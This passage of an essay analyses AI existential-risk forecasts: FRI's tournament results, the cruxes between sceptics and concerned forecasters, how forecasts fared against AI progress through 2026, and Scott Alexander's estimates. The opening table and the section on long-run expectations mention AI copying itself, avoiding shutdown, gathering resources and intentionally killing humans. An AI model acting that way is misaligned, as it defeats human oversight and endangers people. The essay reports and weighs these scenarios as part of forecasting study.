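| Event by 2030 | Group | Chance it happens | AI risk if it does | AI risk if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | Sceptics | 1% | 1% | 0.10% |
| | Concerned | 25% | 25% | 22.8% |
| Superforecasters' median for AI extinction reaches 5% | Sceptics | 5% | 1% | 0.02% |
| | Concerned | 30% | 28% | 16.7% |
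| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | Sceptics | 3% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| | Concerned | 20% | 6% | 32.4% |
| Two major powers are formally at war for a year | Sceptics | 2% | 0.20% | 0.12% |
| | Concerned | 11.5% | 40% | 18.9% |

The answer to the first question was expected to reduce the disagreement between the groups most. FRI illustrated this with a sceptic it called Blake, who put the risk at 0.2%, and a concerned participant it called Yael, who put it at 22.9%. If evaluators found the dangerous abilities, Blake's estimate would barely change and Yael's would rise to 30.5%, so they would disagree more. If evaluators didn't find them, Yael's would fall to 19.4%. Both thought the second outcome more likely, so they could expect to end up about 21.7 percentage points apart instead of 22.7. On FRI's logarithmic measure, the answer would remove about 5% of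 their disagreement.

Resolving the best crux FRI found would narrow the dispute only slightly, mainly by reassuring the worried side if nothing happened. Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that short-term expectations explain little of the gap. But they hadn't asked how people would respond to several surprises at once, which might change their views much more.

These conditional forecasts are also shaky. FRI asked the concerned group what the risk would be if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate incidents by 2030. Their median was 37% when they had ten minutes to answer, and 17% when they had an hour and a more carefully worded question. The second figure was lower than their estimate for the case where no such incidents occurred. They also hadn't expected new policies to affect their forecasts much, but several lowered their estimates because of policy news during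 the study.

#### Different expectations for the long run

The evidence for long-term differences was stronger. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the median probability was 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned group. But when FRI asked what year AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450.

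This gap of 405 years partly answers Mowshowitz. The sceptics thought that the last few percent of tasks might take a very long time, as they have with self-driving cars. They expected robots to lag behind software and doubted that training on text would be enough. They also gave a 20% chance that people would build powerful AI but not use it widely, either because of its cost or because they chose to hold back. These views are coherent, but they require the obstacles to last for centuries.

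FRI then asked about a wider set of bad outcomes, which included AI halving the population or causing a collapse in human well-being. Over the next thousand years, the concerned group gave these a 40% chance and the sceptics 30%. Much of this narrowing came from the wider definition. The groups' forecasts for these outcomes by 2100 were 35% and 7.6%, already far closer than their forecasts of existential catastrophe. The rest came from the longer period, because the sceptics expected most of the danger after 2100.

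The groups also disagreed about what goals an AI would have. The concerned group gave a 12% chance that an AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.02%. Their estimates for extinction through human misuse of AI were much closer, at 0.5% and 0.03%. Concerned participants argued that almost any goal gives an AI reasons to gather resources and remove threats. Sceptics replied that this was possible in theory, but that nobody had shown it was likely.

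#### Different ways of thinking

The last explanation was a difference in worldview that goes beyond AI. Rosenberg and colleagues saw many signs of this difference but didn't test it directly. Sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments and assumed that the world usually changes slowly. Concerned participants thought AI was too unusual for past cases to be much of a guide, and pointed out that the arrival of humans had been fatal for many less intelligent species.

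The superforecaster whose doubts about causality McCluskey had described also joined the second study, and later set out the sceptical case as a list of twelve steps, including the development of superintelligence, progress in robotics, acceptance by governments and armies, and a failure of monitoring. If each step has a 90% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all twelve is 0.9¹², or 28%. At 70% each, it is 1.4%. Fairly modest differences at each step can produce a gap about as large as the one between the two groups.

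A concerned participant, whom FRI called Teshi, pointed out that people on that side reason the other way round, by listing the things that must go right for humanity to survive. If there are twelve and each has a 90% chance, the chance of survival is only 28%. The arithmetic is the same, but the answer depends on whether one treats survival or extinction as the default, and neither side had a neutral way to choose.

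The sceptics and the concerned group also trusted different people's judgement. Among the questions due to resolve by 2030, the most informative for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would become more worried. For the concerned group, it was whether alignment researchers would become less worried. The median sceptic's view wouldn't have changed at all if the alignment researchers had changed their minds.

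## What the forecasts scored by 2025, and Alexander's view in 2026

By mid-2025, FRI knew the outcomes of 38 of the XPT's 172 questions and could start comparing the forecasts with events. The questions covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons. FRI published its full report that September, and a shorter account of the findings appears in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

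Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate, even though FRI compared them on questions in the experts' own fields. FRI expressed differences in standard deviations, which measure how widely individual scores spread around the average. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, a gap that chance could easily produce. If scores follow a bell curve, that is the distance from the 50th percentile to the 57th. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at about the 3rd percentile.

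Individual participants failed to beat two formulas that require no judgement, one that predicts no change and one that continues the current trend. The formulas did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly.

Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, because overestimates and underestimates cancel out. That improvement is enough to lift an average forecaster to the 84th percentile. There was weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change formula, but they didn't beat the trend. A median can't remove an error that most participants share, as they did on AI.

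### The AI questions

Both groups had expected slower progress. The table gives the probability that each assigned to the result AI systems went on to achieve.

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems for school students) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY (questions about long reading passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
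| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

The experts rated these results roughly two to four times as likely as the superforecasters did, which is evidence that the experts understood the pace of AI better. Alexander had seen the start of this pattern in 2023, in the forecasts of training costs and the Turing test.

The four results all depended on how fast AI improved, so multiplying their ratios, which gives 65 to 1, overstates the evidence. Suppose a superforecaster gives fast progress a 10% chance and an expert gives it 25%, and that all four results are certain if progress is fast and impossible otherwise. The first result favours the expert by 2.5 to 1. The other three add nothing, because they were then bound to follow, but multiplying all four ratios would give 39 to 1. The real questions were less tightly linked, so the right figure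 is somewhere between a single ratio and 65 to 1, probably much nearer the low end.

On climate technology, the experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters and less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Experts may just tend to expect fast progress in their own field, and AI did progress fast. That makes their lead on the AI questions a little less impressive.

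Superforecasters also underestimated AI progress outside the XPT. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, describes an experiment that the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on tests such as MATH, and the superforecasters missed by the widest margins. By the second year, the machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' were still too low. The Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt did best. Both the experiment and the XPT included MATH, so their results partly reflect the same unexpected progress.

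### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

FRI had wanted to know whether accuracy on the early questions would show whose long-range estimates to trust. It divided participants into quarters by accuracy and compared their estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Participants who were good at predicting other people's forecasts had tended to give lower risks, but those who were good at predicting events had not.

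The data are still consistent with a modest relationship. Luck strongly affects any score based on a few dozen questions, and this shrinks the observed correlation. The observed correlation is the true one multiplied by the square root of the share of score variation that reflects skill. If that share was a quarter, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.15, about the smallest that a sample of 169 people can distinguish from zero. FRI concluded cautiously that short-run accuracy has so far provided limited evidence about whose view of the long-run risks is most credible.

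Being right about how fast AI progresses wouldn't settle how dangerous it is. For AI to cause extinction, it has to become very capable, someone has to lose control of it or misuse it, and then it has to succeed in killing almost everyone. A mathematics test is evidence only about the first step. A person could have predicted all the AI results and still have no idea what goals a much more capable system would have.

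### Forecasts made since the tournament

FRI now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which collects forecasts about AI from experts, superforecasters and the public. The writer Benjamin Todd joined LEAP in August 2025. Just over a year later, Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compared LEAP forecasts and various others with what had happened.

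| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% solved (Todd, who was more bullish than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | 23% (Todd, well above the average forecast) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
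| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised in six months usually took six to eighteen months.

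Expertise was little help in predicting the biggest surprise, which was AI solving a major open mathematics problem. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve one, such as a Millennium Prize problem with its $1 million reward, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. Todd had put the chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027 at 7%.

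Todd blamed some of these misses on treating exponential growth as linear. If a model's score on a hard test doubles from 2% to 4%, steady progress could take it to 8% and then 16%, but someone who draws a straight line expects 6% and then 8%. Todd had also been unsure whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, and had often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. Extrapolation did very well in FRI's study, but a forecaster still has to decide which trend to extend and whether to treat it as linear or exponential.

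Todd's sample leans heavily on Todd's own forecasts, so it isn't neutral. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, a survey of predictions for 2025, gives a milder picture. The median forecasts for AI tests were mostly close, and the only clear underestimate was on the hacking test Cybench.

Todd also noted that most forecasters had been right not to expect large effects on GDP or employment by now. This matters for the XPT because the superforecasters' most distinctive prediction was that the economy would look fairly normal even with impressive AI. Test scores can't refute that prediction. The revenue figures are better evidence against it, but $100 billion is still a very small part of the world economy.

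### Should anyone defer to superforecasters on AI?

Before most of these results, Sempere (2023) argued in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* that excellent forecasters are an imperfect fit for long-term questions. Some people who worry about AI have since gone further and say that superforecasters' views on it should change almost nobody's mind.

One critic argued in an online discussion that there are four good reasons to defer to someone: they have a strong record in the exact field in question, they belong to a profession such as mathematics that reliably weeds out people who are wrong, they keep making arguments that turn out to be correct, or they are honest and far cleverer than you. The critic thought none of these applied to superforecasters on AI. Their forecasts of AI progress had been poor, and the arguments the critic had heard from them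 were mostly about how rarely new technologies cause extinction. A former Metaculus employee added that many professional forecasters had barely heard the case for AI risk and showed no interest in it.

A defender of deference replied that nobody has a proven record on everything that matters here, including AI capabilities, regulation and the spread of technology. The defender thought that people who find no clear expert tend to conclude far too readily that they should trust themselves. The defender also considered it partly circular to dismiss superforecasters for making bad arguments when the dispute was about which arguments were bad. The critic agreed that this meant using one's own views to dismiss the superforecasters' views, but denied that it was circular, because one good reason to defer to people is that their arguments seem correct when checked. The critic thought the real disagreement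 was over which base rate to use, and that advanced AI had more in common with a new intelligent species than with an ordinary technology.

FRI's second study is evidence against the claim that forecasters haven't heard the arguments. The complaint about the forecasters' record is stronger. The defender accepted it too, but wanted someone to work out how much it should change people's views.

In a crude calculation, giving equal weight to the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction from AI and the experts' 3% produces an average of 1.7%. If the AI results favour the experts by four to one, the experts get 80% of the weight and the average rises to 2.5%. Even at 65 to 1, it reaches only 2.96%. The superforecasters' mistakes are a reason to move towards the experts' number, but not past it to 20% or 33%. The calculation assumes that people who predict test scores well are better at predicting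 extinction, and FRI found no sign of that.

### Alexander's 20%

Alexander's own estimate had reached 20% by June 2026, when he listed his views in *My AI Opinions*. He defined a point of no return, after which humans would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. He thought there was a 20% chance that the first AIs to pass this point would want to eliminate humans if companies kept up their current effort on safety, and a 50% chance if they did only as much as ordinary commercial incentives encouraged.

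XPT forecasters estimated the chance of extinction by 2100. Alexander's 20% has no deadline, but his other estimates allow a rough conversion. He gave a 75% chance that AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs would exist by 2045, and a 75% chance that the point of no return would follow within 50 years. If these are independent, the chance of passing that point by 2095 is at least 0.75², or 56%, and 20% of 56% is 11%. His estimate for extinction by 2100 would then be between about 11% and 20%, assuming that an AI that wanted to kill everyone and could do so would act soon. This is well below the 33% he gave in 2023, but even 11% is nearly four times the AI experts' median.

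He also gave a 30% chance that, if the first such AIs didn't eliminate humanity, something else would permanently ruin its prospects, such as a dictatorship or a war on the way to superintelligence. Adding 30% of the remaining 80% brings the total to 44%. This is closer to what Ord meant by existential catastrophe, so the estimate depends heavily on which definition is used.

Alexander's reasons for optimism are mostly about AI itself. Current language models seem surprisingly friendly, and AI systems might work out how to control their successors before any become too dangerous to stop. But he acknowledged that his 20% estimate was imprecise. He thought there was a 40% chance that the United States and China would agree to a well-designed pause in AI development, which should have lowered his estimate to about 12%. He kept it at 20% because he thought a pause was more likely in scenarios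 that were already going well, and that it would mostly delay the danger. He also admitted to possible "over-attachment to a certain number with socially useful properties", such as not sounding too high or too low. In 2023 he had considered keeping his private estimate separate from the one he acted on as a good citizen, but by 2026 the two were harder to distinguish.

The outside view had troubled Alexander in 2023 because it seemed to support a lower estimate than his. By 2026, he thought it gave him reasons to go both higher and lower. Most specialists who work closely on alignment were more pessimistic than he was, while most ordinary AI experts and the general public were less pessimistic, and common sense also suggested a lower risk. He gave the two sides about equal weight as evidence, so he kept his estimate the same.

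Giving the two sides equal weight doesn't necessarily produce 20%, however. If the alignment specialists say 50%, the geometric mean of their odds and those of the XPT's AI experts, who said 3%, is about 15%. Using the superforecasters' 0.38% instead gives about 6%. Alexander's position is reasonable if the optimists he has in mind are near 6%, which would put 20% in the middle, but the XPT's participants gave lower figures than that.

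### An unwelcome forecast

On 2 July 2026, in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander tried two AI systems built for forecasting. Each has a language model research a question at length and then gives a probability. By his account, the best such systems were about as good as the best human forecasters. Later results support him. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of only 0.26 points a question, too little to rule out chance. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

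Alexander asked the two systems how likely it was that the United States and China would sign a treaty to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres. They gave probabilities of 1% and 2.2%. The movement he belongs to had recently put much of its money and energy into achieving such a treaty, and he put the chance of an agreed pause at 40%. The difference in wording between the two questions is too small to explain such a large gap.

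He had an "uh oh" moment and then rejected the forecasts. He reasoned that a treaty like this was probably outside the range of questions the systems were good at, and that AI experts, including many safety advocates, had beaten superforecasters at predicting the course of AI. He admitted that this looked bad in an essay about how other people would be too stubborn to trust AI forecasters.

The excuse is only partly convincing. The experts' better record is mainly on what AI can do, and whether two governments will sign a treaty is much more like the political questions on which superforecasters built their reputation. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, makes a similar point about the people who have predicted AI well. In one well-known scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, the technical predictions were mostly more accurate than the political and cultural ones, which were mostly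 wrong. Alexander could answer that the treaty depends partly on AI, since he expected an alarming accident to make governments more willing to negotiate, and a forecaster who underestimates AI would miss that. Even so, it's hard to explain the difference between 2% and 40% this way.

On 19 November, in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) called AI a "forecasting anomaly", a field where methods that work well elsewhere seem to break down. He wrote that the best human and AI forecasters had underestimated its progress every year. That summer they had given only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2026, and OpenAI published a solution within months. He acknowledged that some experts see no anomaly. They have a case, since one long acceleration in AI progress could make many forecasts fail together, as it did with the four tests in the XPT.

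### Questions for 2030

The next large group of XPT questions resolves in 2030. Some are about the economy, such as how many people in rich countries are in the labour force and how much of American GDP comes from software and information services. These will test the superforecasters' expectation of an ordinary world more directly than any benchmark has. FRI also plans to check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years have different views about extinction.

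On another question, the superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and the experts 9%, that Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. If he does, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91.
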